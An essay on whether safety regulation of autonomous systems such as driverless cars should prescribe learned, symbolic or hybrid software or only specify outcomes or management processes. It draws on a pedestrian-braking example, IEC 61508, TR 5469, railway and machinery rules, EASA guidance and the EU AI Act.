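# Should safety rules dictate how autonomous systems are built? Machine learning, symbolic AI and outcome-based requirements

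## Two ways to build an autonomous system and three ways to regulate it

An autonomous system, such as a driverless car or pilotless aircraft, uses software to make decisions without human control. Many such systems are also safety-critical, a term that *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Luckcuck, 2021) applies to any system whose failure may lead to serious injury, death, or ecological or financial disaster. Governments and standards bodies have long regulated dangerous machines, but with machine learning they must now decide whether their rules should dictate how engineers build the software or only how safely the finished machine behaves.

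Engineers have two basic ways to produce that behaviour. In a symbolic system, it comes from rules or logic that people wrote and can read. In a learned system, it comes from parameters, which are numbers that a training procedure fits to data; a neural network can contain millions of them. A hybrid system combines learned and symbolic parts, and is called "neuro-symbolic" when the two are closely combined. Luckcuck describes the trade-off between symbolic and learned systems. Symbolic software is easier to inspect and verify, but somebody has to write down all the knowledge it needs, and some problems are hard to express as rules. Learning suits tasks that nobody knows how to describe logically, such as recognising a person in a photograph, but the result is much harder to inspect.

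### A car that must brake for a pedestrian

A car must brake when a pedestrian is in its path, and this small task illustrates the differences. In Arizona in 2018, a self-driving test car failed at it and killed a woman crossing the road at night. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) recounts that the software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but could not determine whether she was a cyclist, a pedestrian or an unknown object, and that the human supervising the car was distracted.

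Whatever the method, engineers begin with a specification, which states what the system must and must not do. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) built SMIRK, an open-source pedestrian brake that runs in a driving simulator, and describe it in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. Its top-level requirement is to begin an emergency stop "if and only if" the car is about to hit a pedestrian. The "if" guards against missing a pedestrian, and the "only if" guards against ghost braking, where the car brakes hard for no reason. Borg and colleagues rate ghost braking as potentially fatal too, because the driver has no chance to counteract it.

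In a symbolic version, radar measures the distance *d* to whatever lies ahead and the car's instruments measure its speed *v*. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses a suitable set of braking rules, based on two figures. The first is the time to collision, *d*/*v*. The second is a warning index, calculated by subtracting the car's stopping distance from *d* and dividing the result by the distance the car covers in a driver's two-second reaction time. If both figures are above fixed thresholds, the car does not brake. If one is at or below its threshold, the car brakes lightly, and if both are, it brakes as hard as it can. At 20 metres per second and 50 metres from an obstacle, the time to collision is 2.5 seconds, and a car that can slow by 8 metres per second every second needs 25 metres to stop. The rules fit on half a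 page, and an engineer can read them and see which number to change.

Rules of this kind also suit formal verification, which is mathematical proof that a model of a system meets its specification. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) opens with a deliberately simple case. A car is at distance *p* from a point it must not reach. At least once every *T* seconds, the software picks a velocity *v*, negative when the car is approaching the point, and the car adopts it instantly. The rule is to pick only velocities for which *p* + *Tv* > 0. With 10 metres left and at most half a second between decisions, for example, the rule permits any approach slower than 20 metres per second. Suppose *p* is positive when the software chooses. Until the next choice, the car moves steadily from *p* towards *p* + *Tv*, and since both are positive,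 so is every position between them. The next choice therefore also starts from a positive position, and the same reasoning applies for the rest of the trip.

Prebet and colleagues then prove the same kind of result for a more realistic car with limited brakes, a varying reaction time and another car ahead or behind in a single lane. The proof assumes that the car observes its surroundings at least every *T* seconds and can always brake with some minimum force, and that the other car never reverses or exceeds a maximum speed. It also assumes that the measured positions are correct. A purely symbolic pedestrian brake has trouble meeting that last condition, because engineers have no good way to write rules for what a person looks like to a camera.

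A fully learned version has no such difficulty, since one neural network turns the camera image straight into a braking force. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) examines a controller of this type for a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The network is stored as numbers, and no line in the file represents a safe distance. To prove some safety properties anyway, the researchers replaced the camera with a second network that generates images for any given distance, joined the two networks, and computed sets of states from which the car is guaranteed to be safe. The guarantee covers only the generated images, so it is weaker than one that covers a real road. Analysing more than three time steps at once became impractical because the combined network grew too large. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct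 Perception Neural Networks*, had already named size as an obstacle, along with the difficulty of defining mathematically which images the network may receive. Better tools can help with size, but they do not supply a formal description of every image that contains a pedestrian.

The camera image causes much of the trouble, more than learning itself does. When a network receives a position and returns a velocity, a verification program can check whether *p* + *Tv* > 0 for every permitted position. Prebet and colleagues used a fuller version of this method to map all the unsafe behaviour of two trained highway-driving networks. A run-time monitor, which is a separate component, can use the same condition to check each command while the car is moving and substitute a safe one when the network's choice would break the limit.

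SMIRK is a hybrid. Ordinary code calculates the time to collision from radar data. When that falls below four seconds, a learned detector examines the camera image for a pedestrian, and a second learned component rejects images unlike the training data. A few written rules then check that the detection is plausible, for instance that the pedestrian is on the ground. If the detection passes these checks, the car brakes. An engineer can read everything except the two learned parts, but the braking decision depends on both.

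Cleaveland and colleagues' experiment shows how much depends on them. It joined the readable braking rules above to a learned object detector. The specification, a single line of logic, required the car to stay more than five metres from the obstacle at all times. Despite the readable rules, the car crashed in 330 of 500 simulated approaches, which started 50 metres away at 20 metres per second. The researchers had also measured how often the detector recognised the obstacle at each distance, put error margins around those frequencies, and computed bounds on the probability of a safe stop. The bounds contained the rate observed in simulation, so the mathematical analysis was sound even though the car usually crashed.

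### Evidence, and two ways of going wrong

Testing needs no access to the inside of the software, so an engineer can test all three versions the same way, by putting a pedestrian in front of the car and recording whether it stops. The number of possible cases limits how much testing can cover. Borg and colleagues counted 2,430 combinations of car speed and pedestrian type, position, speed and angle, and chose 25 scenarios that together covered every pair of conditions. SMIRK avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres away, and the car hit them although SMIRK detected the pedestrian at the first possible moment and began to brake.

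A safety case gathers such evidence into a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. SMIRK's safety case rests on 34 separate documents and data sets, even though it covers only very easy driving conditions, in clear daylight on a rural road with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Assembling a safety case also reveals trade-offs that a pass result alone would not show. SMIRK's component for rejecting unfamiliar images cut false detections within 80 metres from 0.21 to 0.015 per hundred images, which SMIRK needed to meet its limit of 0.1. But the component also raised the share of pedestrians missed within 50 metres from 0.18% to 3.2%. The requirement allowed 7%, so the system passed, but someone had to judge that the drop in false detections justified missing more pedestrians.

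The requirement can itself be wrong. SMIRK's requirement covers people in upright poses, and Borg and colleagues state that they did not design the system for people sitting or lying on the road. That limit is reasonable in a simulator demonstration, but in a car on sale it would be a specification error, because the car could run over someone who had collapsed in the road without violating its requirements. If the same car failed to brake for someone standing in plain view, that would be an implementation error, because the specification correctly covers that case. Luckcuck quotes the software engineer Barry Boehm's version of the distinction, in which verification answers "Am I building the product right?" and validation answers "Am I building the right product?"

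Both errors occur under either method. A programmer can mistype a braking threshold or correctly type one that is too low. In a learned system, a gap in the specification tends to carry over into the data. SMIRK's data requirements, for example, call for images of upright pedestrians from every angle, so the network has no examples of people on the ground to learn from. Formal verification does not fix such a gap, because a proof takes the specification as given. Testing reveals it only if someone thinks to test the missing case, for example by laying a dummy on the road.

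Some failures fall between the two. Prebet and colleagues found that the simulator supplied for their case study did not match the written specification that came with it, so networks trained in the simulator learned behaviour that was unsafe under the specification. Luckcuck calls the corresponding mismatch between a design-time model and the world the "reality gap". Car engineers use slightly different categories. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions, while ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when every part works as intended, including those caused by a detector that is not good enough at recognising people.

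### Method, outcome and management rules

Scholars of regulation classify rules by the stage of a firm's work at which they intervene. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, distinguish the planning, acting and output stages. Technology-based rules apply to the acting stage and specify the technologies or steps a firm must use. Performance-based rules specify the output. Management-based rules apply to the planning stage and require the firm to identify hazards, decide how to reduce them, monitor the results and correct problems. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) makes nearly the same distinctions but calls detailed rules about behaviour, technology or process "prescriptive".

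Applied to autonomous systems, the three types are method rules, outcome rules and management rules. Method rules require, exclude or single out a technique. Outcome rules state the safety result and leave the choice of technique open. Management rules require the developer to run and document a process for finding and reducing risks. For the braking car, they might read as follows.

- Method rule: "No component whose behaviour comes from training data shall take part in the decision to brake for a pedestrian."
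- Outcome rule: "At any speed up to 70 km/h the car shall stop without touching the pedestrian in each of the listed test scenarios, and shall not brake in the listed scenarios where the road is clear."
- Management rule: "The manufacturer shall identify the conditions in which the car could miss a pedestrian or brake without cause, reduce those risks, record the evidence in a safety case, and correct faults that appear in use."

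The method rule bars SMIRK and the camera-to-brake network before anyone has tested them, and allows a symbolic brake however badly it performs. The outcome rule applies regardless of what is inside the car. Cleaveland and colleagues' hybrid would fail it because of its crash record, and SMIRK would probably fail too if the list included a pedestrian running towards the car from 20 metres away. Under the management rule, an inspector examines the manufacturer's reasoning as well as the car, or even instead of it.

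Each type of rule affects specification errors differently. An outcome rule is itself a specification, so a regulator who lists only upright pedestrians repeats SMIRK's omission for the whole industry. A method rule does not settle whether a system must detect people lying in the road. A management rule at least requires someone to search for such gaps, though the usefulness of that search depends on enforcement. Coglianese and Lazer cite a Massachusetts law that required firms to draw up plans to reduce their use of toxic chemicals, but not to carry them out.

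Coglianese and Lazer also explain when each type of rule can work. Outcome rules need a result that the government can measure at reasonable cost. Technology-based rules suit an industry whose firms operate alike and whose technology changes slowly, because a regulator can find one good solution and prescribe it. The case for management rules is strongest where firms vary and results are hard to measure. Braking for pedestrians is easy to measure, at least for the scenarios on the list. Coglianese and Crum favour management rules for AI in general, but they accept that a regulator could reasonably hold an AI-assisted brake to the same performance test as any other brake. They expect such tests to be much harder to apply to general-purpose models, whose uses nobody can list in advance.

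### What a regulator should bind

A developer choosing a method and a regulator writing a rule face different problems. Luckcuck advises engineers to have symbolic components take a system's high-level decisions and to use a governor, a kind of run-time monitor, to keep each learned component within safe limits. Someone can think this is excellent advice and still oppose a law that compels it, arguing that the regulator knows less than the developer about the particular machine, or that the law will still be in force when the advice is out of date. Someone can also coherently support a rule that would be bad advice for some developers. A careful company might build a safer car with a learned brake than without one, but a regulator who cannot tell careful companies from careless ones might still have reason to forbid learned brakes to all of them.

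The question is whether a safety goal for an autonomous system can justify a binding rule that requires or excludes learned, symbolic or hybrid software, when the regulator could instead specify the required result or require a process for managing the risk. Evidence that one method tends to produce safer machines is not enough, because a defender of a method rule must also show that it would protect people better than an outcome rule or a management rule aimed at the same danger, after counting any safety lost when developers give up the excluded method.

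## Standards and laws that single out machine learning

Few real rules are as strict as the method rule imagined for the braking car, which kept every trained component out of the decision to brake. Rules that single out machine learning come in four strengths. Some ban the technique whatever evidence the developer has. Others discourage it but let developers use it if they can give reasons. Some laws allow it but require an outside body to examine any product that uses it. Some regulators admit it in stages, beginning with the uses they know how to check. A method rule can also require a technique, as the US Department of Defense once did with the programming language Ada.

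Most of these rules appear in technical standards written by committees of engineers. The standards have no legal force of their own, but Ladkin (2024) points out in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* that courts look even to purely advisory documents from standards bodies for evidence of what the profession considers good practice.

### Bans

Outright bans are harder to find than the literature suggests. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report usually called TR 5469, states that some international standards explicitly forbid AI, but names none. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (Sovrano and Masetti, 2022) names two, IEC 60880 for computers in nuclear power plants and DO-178C for aircraft software. It states that both ban AI at high integrity levels, but quotes no clause from either. A standard can also keep machine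 learning out without banning it, by demanding evidence that nobody knows how to produce for a trained network. The most influential safety standard in industry seems to work this way.

### What "not recommended" means in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems, and the basis for standards covering railways, machinery and process plants. It applies to safety functions, such as the one that stops a press when a hand enters. Each function gets a safety integrity level (SIL), a grade from 1 to 4 for how reliably it must work. Engineers set the SIL by asking what would happen if the function failed and what else would reduce the risk. Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, stress that engineers treat the control system as a black box at this step, so a neural network and a set of relays doing the same job get the same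 SIL. According to *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020), the levels range from roughly one failure in 100,000 hours (about eleven years of continuous running) at SIL 1 to one in 100 million hours at SIL 4. For functions that rarely have to act, the standard limits failures per use rather than per hour.

Up to this point the standard is an outcome rule, but for software it becomes a method rule. Hardware wears out at random, at a rate engineers can calculate. Conventional software fails because of design mistakes, and nobody can count the ones that remain. Part 3 of the standard, IEC 61508-3, therefore lists development techniques in tables and grades each one at each SIL as highly recommended, recommended, neutral or not recommended. The hardware part of the standard uses the same grades. Omron's *Is it necessary to choose techniques and measures* explains that, under that part, a developer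 must set out the rationale for leaving out a highly recommended technique or using one that is "positively not recommended". A developer can therefore, in principle, use even a technique with the lowest grade by justifying it.

In the 2010 edition, the software architecture table grades "Artificial intelligence – fault correction" as neutral at SIL 1 and "not recommended" at SIL 2, 3 and 4. Software that reconfigures itself while running is also "not recommended" at those three levels. Sovrano and Masetti, citing a companion table, explain that AI may make it harder to show that software is correct, free of design faults, simple enough to understand, predictable and testable. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by the chip maker Analog Devices, says that "Functional safety loves simplicity" and that AI is too complex.

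The best-known rule against machine learning is narrower than its reputation, because the entry is limited to "fault correction". Braband and Schäbe, who work for the train maker Siemens Mobility and the certification company TÜV Rheinland, quote the explanation in Part 7 of the standard, which describes AI that forecasts and corrects faults in a control system and supports its maintenance and supervision. They argue that the entry does not cover a network that does the controlling itself, because such a network is not a reaction to a fault. The wording supports them, and it also suggests that the committee had symbolic, rule-based AI in mind. It describes rules that "might be derived directly from the specifications and checked against these", whereas the parameters of a pedestrian detector are not derived from a specification.

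Others interpret the standard much more broadly. Sovrano and Masetti write that it practically forbids AI in many kinds of critical infrastructure. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) links the entry to fault correction, but concludes that current standards disallow or strongly prohibit machine learning because its behaviour is probabilistic and it can continue to learn. *AI at work* (2021) describes a gap more than a prohibition, stating that IEC 61508 makes no provision for the peculiarities of AI, especially software that learns.

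The wider reading is probably right about the effect, though the AI row is not the main cause. An annex to TR 5469, printed in full in the Indian edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC TR 5469* (2024), assesses which techniques in the tables of IEC 61508-3 a developer could still apply to AI. Error-detecting codes and performance testing are easy to apply. Coding standards suit the software libraries underneath a neural network but are "very difficult" to apply to the network itself, and formal verification is "hardly possible for the whole AI system". IEC 61508-3 also calls for developers to trace each software requirement back to a safety requirement. If the safety requirement is to detect every pedestrian, someone has to define all the cases, and the annex gives a person in a wheelchair as an example that is easy to miss. A developer who cannot apply these techniques has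 a great deal to justify even if the AI row does not apply, so deleting that row would not make the standard neutral between symbolic and learned software.

Two proposals would change the approach more deeply. Braband and Schäbe would treat a trained system's wrong outputs like random hardware failures and give them part of the permitted failure rate. SIL 3 allows about one dangerous failure in ten million hours, so a network given half of that allowance could fail dangerously no more than once in twenty million hours. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) proposes dropping the tables for machine learning altogether. Developers would choose their own measures and argue in an assurance case, also called a safety case, that these are sufficient for their machine. That would replace a method rule with a management rule. The proposal came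 from a German project on mobile robots, whose makers depend on machine learning and find that the standards give them no way to use it for safety.

### Software technology classes

The third edition of IEC 61508 instead sorts software into three technology classes, according to whether anyone knows how to assure it. The idea comes from TR 5469, which defines the classes as follows.

- Class I: developers can build and review the technology using existing functional safety standards.
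- Class II: existing standards are not fully sufficient, but developers can identify additional requirements and methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction.
- Class III: existing standards cannot be applied, and no known additional methods can establish the required properties.

Different parts of a neural network system can fall into different classes. Under TR 5469, the ordinary code that runs the network can be class I, while a deep learning model is expected to be class II or III. The definitions do not mention training data, so a learned system could in principle be class I. The report's introduction describes a favourable case, in which a known scientific relationship connects inputs to outputs and the model is transparent and sufficiently complete. The two highway-driving networks whose unsafe behaviour Prebet and colleagues mapped in full could reasonably be placed in class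 II. Class II would be much harder to justify for the camera-to-brake network.

TR 5469 combines the class with a usage level, which records how close the AI is to the safety function. For class I software, existing standards are enough at every usage level. The table shows the other two classes.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2 | Part of the safety-related system; it can make automated decisions at A1 but not at A2, where it might only run diagnostics | Existing standards plus additional requirements | No adequate methods known |
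| B1, B2 | Used only while engineers develop the safety-related system | Existing standards plus additional requirements | No adequate methods known |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | Existing standards plus additional requirements | No adequate methods known |
| D | Outside the safety function and separated so that it cannot affect it | Existing standards | Existing standards |

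The software may keep learning in operation only at level D. The reason for this limit is that engineers verify the system's current behaviour, and each later update moves it away from what they tested. This applies to any kind of learning system.

*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) describes a learned system for ships taking on hydrogen fuel. If gas leaks, the system estimates the leak rate from early sensor readings, predicts how the gas will spread, and shows operators a map with error margins. A separate, conventional controller shuts everything down when the hydrogen concentration is high enough to burn. Because of that separation, Flehmig and colleagues assign their system to level D, and they note that this classification would also allow it to be updated online.

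The assignment is open to question. The forecast is meant to let operators act early and avoid the emergency shutdown, which would lower how often the safety system has to act. TR 5469's own example of level C is an AI technique that raises or lowers that frequency. The developers' own judgement of the level determines which restrictions apply. At level C, the system could not learn in operation, and if it were class II, it would also have to meet additional requirements.

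ISO/IEC TS 22440 is to supply the additional requirements for class II. TR 5469 only offers guidance, whereas TS 22440 sets requirements for developers to use together with existing safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, the project page of the German standards body DIN. The draft scope of the new IEC 61508 covers class I software, and class II software in combination with TS 22440, according to *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, the British standards body BSI's page on the draft of Part 1. The scope has no corresponding provision for class III, although the hardware that runs such software can still receive a SIL.

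For some software this could be stricter than the 2010 edition, which let developers use a "not recommended" technique if they wrote down a rationale. Class III software would have no route to conformity, which is closer to a ban than anything in the old tables. However, if researchers find a convincing way to verify a kind of network, that kind moves into class II without the committee having to rewrite the definitions.

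The new edition was not yet in force at the start of December 2026. IEC's catalogue entry for Part 3, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), gives 13 November 2026 as the close of voting but still lists the edition as in development. The entry for Part 1 has the same date and status. TS 22440 is further behind. Flehmig and colleagues described it in October 2026 as under development, and its third part, on examples of application, had only completed a round of comments on a committee draft in April. If IEC publishes the new edition first, developers of class II software will have to meet requirements that are not yet final.

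Ladkin criticises the scheme's underlying assumptions about AI. TR 5469 divides an AI component into a model, which holds the knowledge, and an algorithm, which uses the model to produce, for instance, a prediction. The algorithm resembles an ordinary software library, so engineers can often assure it under the existing rules. Ladkin's counterexample is adaptive flight control. In the early 2000s NASA flew a modified F-15 fighter with a neural network that was meant to let the pilot keep normal control after the aircraft lost some of its control surfaces. Such a controller issues commands instead of predictions. It contains the neural network, and a wrong command can cause a crash, so nobody could treat it as a library. Ladkin concludes that TR 5469's guidance does not fit such controllers.

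Part of the objection can be answered, because prediction is only the report's example of an output, as Ladkin acknowledges. If the trained network counts as the model and the code that runs it as the algorithm, the scheme fits a controller whose training ended before take-off. It does not fit one that keeps learning in flight, because the training code then helps to determine every command, but TR 5469 already confines that kind of learning to level D. Ladkin also complains that the report defines neither "model" nor "algorithm". The published version defines "AI model" but not "algorithm". This matters because the part that counts as algorithm can often be assured by existing methods, so a developer who counts more of the system as algorithm has less to prove.

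### The railway standard keeps its restriction

EN 50716, the European standard for railway software, addresses learned systems more directly. Its table of architectural techniques lists "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning", with a neutral entry at Basic Integrity, the grade below SIL 1, and restrictive entries at higher grades. In April 2026 the responsible committee circulated a draft amendment on AI, for comment by 26 June. iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications* reproduces much of the draft, which adds explanation and guidance but leaves the restriction unchanged.

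The committee's general reason is that no mature, widely accepted standards exist for verifying AI in safety-critical systems, so it cannot refer developers to any. It also explains that training removes the usual evidence that a system meets its requirements. In conventional development, engineers divide a system requirement into smaller ones until each corresponds to a component that somebody can check. A trained network gets its behaviour from examples, and nobody can trace a requirement to a particular part of it.

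The draft then lists four "hard" problems, meaning problems that no existing or emerging technique can confidently be expected to solve. Training data may leave out a situation that later occurs on the line. Testers cannot see the structure of the trained software, so they do not know how much of it their tests have covered. The network is useful because it generalises to cases nobody defined beforehand, but this generalisation also makes it difficult to check that it has learned the right function. An attacker may be able to cause the network to give wrong outputs by making small changes to its input.

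The second problem is overstated as a general claim, since Prebet and colleagues obtained complete maps of unsafe behaviour for their two networks. But all four problems remain for a train that has to recognise obstacles on the track, because it needs a camera. The committee's reasons concern what a developer can demonstrate, not accidents or comparisons in which learned software did worse than conventional software.

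The amendment's table applies to software that runs on the railway, and the draft states that it is "not directly applicable" to support tools or to the production of source code. A developer may therefore use generative AI to write code or test cases if the result meets the usual requirements. Under the draft, developers should also consider recording the versions of models and data that such tools depend on, since a cloud service can change without notice. TR 5469 has no adequate methods for class III technology, even when engineers use it only during development, so a code-writing model in that class would be a problem under the report even though the railway draft would accept it.

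### Compulsory outside assessment for machinery

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, is binding law and applies from January 2027. It allows machine learning in safety functions but limits who can assess them. Manufacturers of many machines may assess for themselves whether their products meet the safety requirements, but six categories need third-party assessment. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* (2023) lists these categories. Four are mechanical, including vehicle lifts. The other two are safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" and machines that have such systems built in. A safety component with hand-written software falls into neither of these two, however complicated the software is.

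The regulation also sets out when the European Commission should add a category to this list. The category must present a serious inherent risk and meet at least one of four further conditions: repeated accidents, repeated misuse of the relevant standards, a lack of harmonised standards covering the requirements, or uncertainty about how to assess the risk of a new technology. Under either of the last two, a technology can qualify before it has hurt anyone. The Commission can also remove a category or move it to a less strict list as knowledge improves, which makes this rule easier to correct than a ban written into the body of a law.

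The regulation does not define "self-evolving", and the term's meaning is disputed. Most learned systems on the market are frozen, meaning their parameters no longer change after training. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, argues that these systems still count as self-evolving because their behaviour evolved during training and can still be hard to predict. The company sells AI assessments, so it benefits from a broad reading. By contrast, the IoT M2M Council's *EU Agrees Embedded Tech Regulatory Changes* gives the example of an industrial algorithm that continuously updates itself.

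The ordinary meaning of the words favours the narrow reading, since a frozen network does not evolve, but the purpose of the rule favours the broad one. TR 5469 allows learning in operation only where the software cannot affect a safety function, so a category restricted to safety functions that keep learning would cover little except products that engineers are already advised not to build. The choice of reading determines, for example, whether the machine learning categories require an outside examiner to assess a frozen pedestrian detector in a warehouse vehicle. Until the Commission or a court settles the point, a cautious manufacturer will probably pay for the assessment.

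A 2026 amendment left open whether safety rules should dictate how autonomous systems are built. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, places additional duties on high-risk systems, and makers of machinery faced two overlapping assessments. The amending regulation of 8 July 2026, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), came into force on 27 July. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, the AI Act's technical obligations for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to machinery, so one assessment should be enough, but the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules by 2 August 2028. Self-evolving safety components must still undergo third-party assessment, as the IoT M2M Council also notes.

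### Admission in stages in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) started from the position that it had no accepted way to certify machine learning, and has since issued guidance in stages. Its first concept paper, *First usable guidance for Level 1 machine learning applications*, covered only systems that assist people. A second issue in 2024 added Level 2. AIN (2024) quotes the agency as defining Level 1 applications as "those enhancing human capabilities", while Level 2 introduces "human-AI teaming", where a system can take decisions automatically under human oversight.

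EASA began formal rulemaking in November 2025 with a proposal called NPA 2025-07, which it describes as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, intended to maintain the current level of safety. The proposal covers Levels 1 and 2. Unmanned Airspace reports that it applies only to systems that learn from data, either by supervised learning, where the examples come with correct answers, or by unsupervised learning, where the software looks for patterns without them. EASA intends to add other kinds of AI later, including reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, and knowledge-based, hybrid and generative AI. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the agency planned a second proposal for 2026, to incorporate the general framework into the rules for each area of aviation.

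EASA addresses supervised learning first and leaves knowledge-based systems to the later group, along with generative models, so its order does not favour symbolic AI. The agency restricts both the kind of learning and the amount of authority the system has, so a supervised network can be allowed to advise the pilot but not to replace them.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, also wants someone to be able to understand or trace how a system reaches a decision. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, it calls "black box" systems that fail this test unsuitable and rejects the idea that the label "AI" justifies less control or understanding. Taken literally, the test would exclude many deep neural networks that EASA's first stage is designed to admit.

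## Rules that state a result and leave the method open

A legislature can avoid choosing between symbolic and learned software by writing only the safety result into law. This approach follows the principle of technology neutrality, which holds that law should not favour or disfavour a particular technology. *Technology Neutrality as a Way to Future-Proof Regulation* (Ojanen, 2025) dates the principle's influence in the EU to the late 1990s. The principle first entered EU law in a 2002 directive on communications networks, which left the choice between competing networks to the market. Emissions trading is also technology-neutral because it rewards firms for cutting carbon without telling them how.

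### The case for neutrality and its costs

Regulators seldom know in advance which technique will turn out best. Ojanen cites the Collingridge dilemma, which is that a technology's effects are hard to predict until it is in wide use, and by then it is hard to regulate. A regulator who requires one method early may commit an industry to the wrong one, whereas competing developers can try several. But this argument depends on somebody measuring the result, because competition will favour the cheaper brake if buyers and inspectors cannot tell a safe one from a dangerous one.

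Named techniques also go out of date, as the dispute over the AI entry in IEC 61508 illustrates. Ojanen reports a counter-argument from the legal scholar Paul Ohm, who sees an advantage in laws that name a technology because legislatures return to the subject more regularly. A sunset clause also brings a law back to the legislature, on a fixed date, because the law lapses unless it is renewed.

Neutral rules are also arguably fairer. If two cars are equally likely to hit a pedestrian, a rule that allows one and bans the other because of their software protects nobody. In practice, however, regulators can't observe risk directly and must judge it from evidence. Developers of symbolic software can often offer proofs and line-by-line reviews that developers of neural networks cannot. A regulator applying a neutral rule can therefore require equally strong evidence from both and still approve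 only one.

Technology-neutral laws tend to be vague, which reduces legal certainty and leaves others to fill in the details. Under the EU's AI Act, much of that work falls to CEN and CENELEC, European standards bodies in which industry has strong influence. Ojanen warns that companies could capture the process and that technical language could obscure political choices. Ojanen also observes that neutrality works mainly at a high level of abstraction and that rules become more technology-specific as people put them into practice. A statute that requires only adequate safety could therefore rely on a standard that discourages machine learning, and together they would in effect regulate the method without any legislature having voted to do so.

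### How the AI Act came to define AI

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, published in April 2021, defined software as AI if its developers had used a technique from an attached list. The list covered machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based approaches, and statistical methods. The Commission nevertheless called this definition as technology-neutral as possible. The legal scholar Lerch suggests in *All Agents Created Equal* that such laws qualify as technology-neutral by listing almost every possible technique. Such a list hardly discriminates between techniques, but it still goes out of date when someone invents a new one.

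During the negotiations, member states' governments and AI companies pressed for a narrower definition based on machine learning, which they thought would give more legal certainty. The European Parliament wanted a uniform, neutral definition that could also cover future systems. The final Act dropped the list. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system, with some degree of autonomy, that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Techniques are named only in a recital, part of the explanatory text at the front of the law. The recital lists machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches as ways to build systems that infer, and it excludes systems that merely execute rules written entirely by people.

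The braking cars described earlier roughly illustrate this boundary, although cars fall mainly under their own approval rules. The camera-to-brake network is AI under the final definition, and so is SMIRK, because it has a learned detector. The radar brake with two fixed thresholds is probably not AI, even if those thresholds are dangerously low. A program that draws its own conclusions from written knowledge is AI, even if people wrote all of that knowledge. The Act is therefore fairly neutral between kinds of AI, but it treats AI differently from simpler software that could do the same damage.

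Much of the argument over the definition of AI came from confusing those two kinds of neutrality. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, complained that a broad definition violated neutrality, arguing that only uninterpretable machine learning raised new concerns. Ojanen replies that the think tank is asking for technology-specific regulation, because its approach would separate machine learning from symbolic reasoning. Ojanen is right about neutrality between AI techniques, but the think tank has a point about fairness, because an expert system no more dangerous than ordinary software should not face heavier duties just because the law calls it AI.

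ChatGPT's arrival in late 2022 exposed a different weakness in the draft, which regulated AI according to its intended use. A general-purpose model has no single intended use, so the final Act regulates such models directly. Their providers must supply technical documentation and a summary of the training data, among other things. The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations pose systemic risk, and it gives their providers heavier duties, including adversarial testing and incident reporting. France, Germany and Italy objected that the Act was meant to regulate the application of AI "and not the technology as such".

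Ojanen accepts that these provisions partly break with neutrality, but concludes that they made the Act more future-proof, because without them it would have been badly out of date by the time it took effect. Ojanen bases this conclusion on a reading of the Act and eight related policy documents, and measures success by the range of systems the law can cover. Ojanen acknowledges that the Act's actual durability will depend on enforcement. Even so, the case shows that naming a technology does not always shorten a law's life.

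It gives much less support to the stricter method rules that exclude a technique. The provisions for general-purpose models let developers build them in any way, and use generality and training effort only to decide who must follow a set of management rules. The training threshold can go out of date, as Ojanen notes, citing models such as DeepSeek-R1 that need relatively little computing power, but the Commission can change it without a new act of parliament.

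### Approving driverless cars

Rules for driverless cars show how much a regulator can demand without choosing a method. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs type approval, in which an authority approves a vehicle design before the manufacturer sells it. The original version, since amended, covers driverless vehicles that operate in a predefined area or on a fixed route, and cars that park themselves. These vehicles must be free of "unreasonable risk", meaning they must not be more dangerous overall than manually driven vehicles doing comparable work. The regulation suggests a limit of one death per ten million hours of operation but allows manufacturers to justify a different measure. Demonstrating that a vehicle meets the suggested limit takes a great deal of driving.

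Some of its requirements closely resemble the outcome rule imagined for the braking car. At speeds up to 60 km/h, the vehicle must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at no more than 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, the vehicle must reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h. In a test for ghost braking, the vehicle must not brake hard for something it can safely drive over, such as a manhole lid or a small branch.

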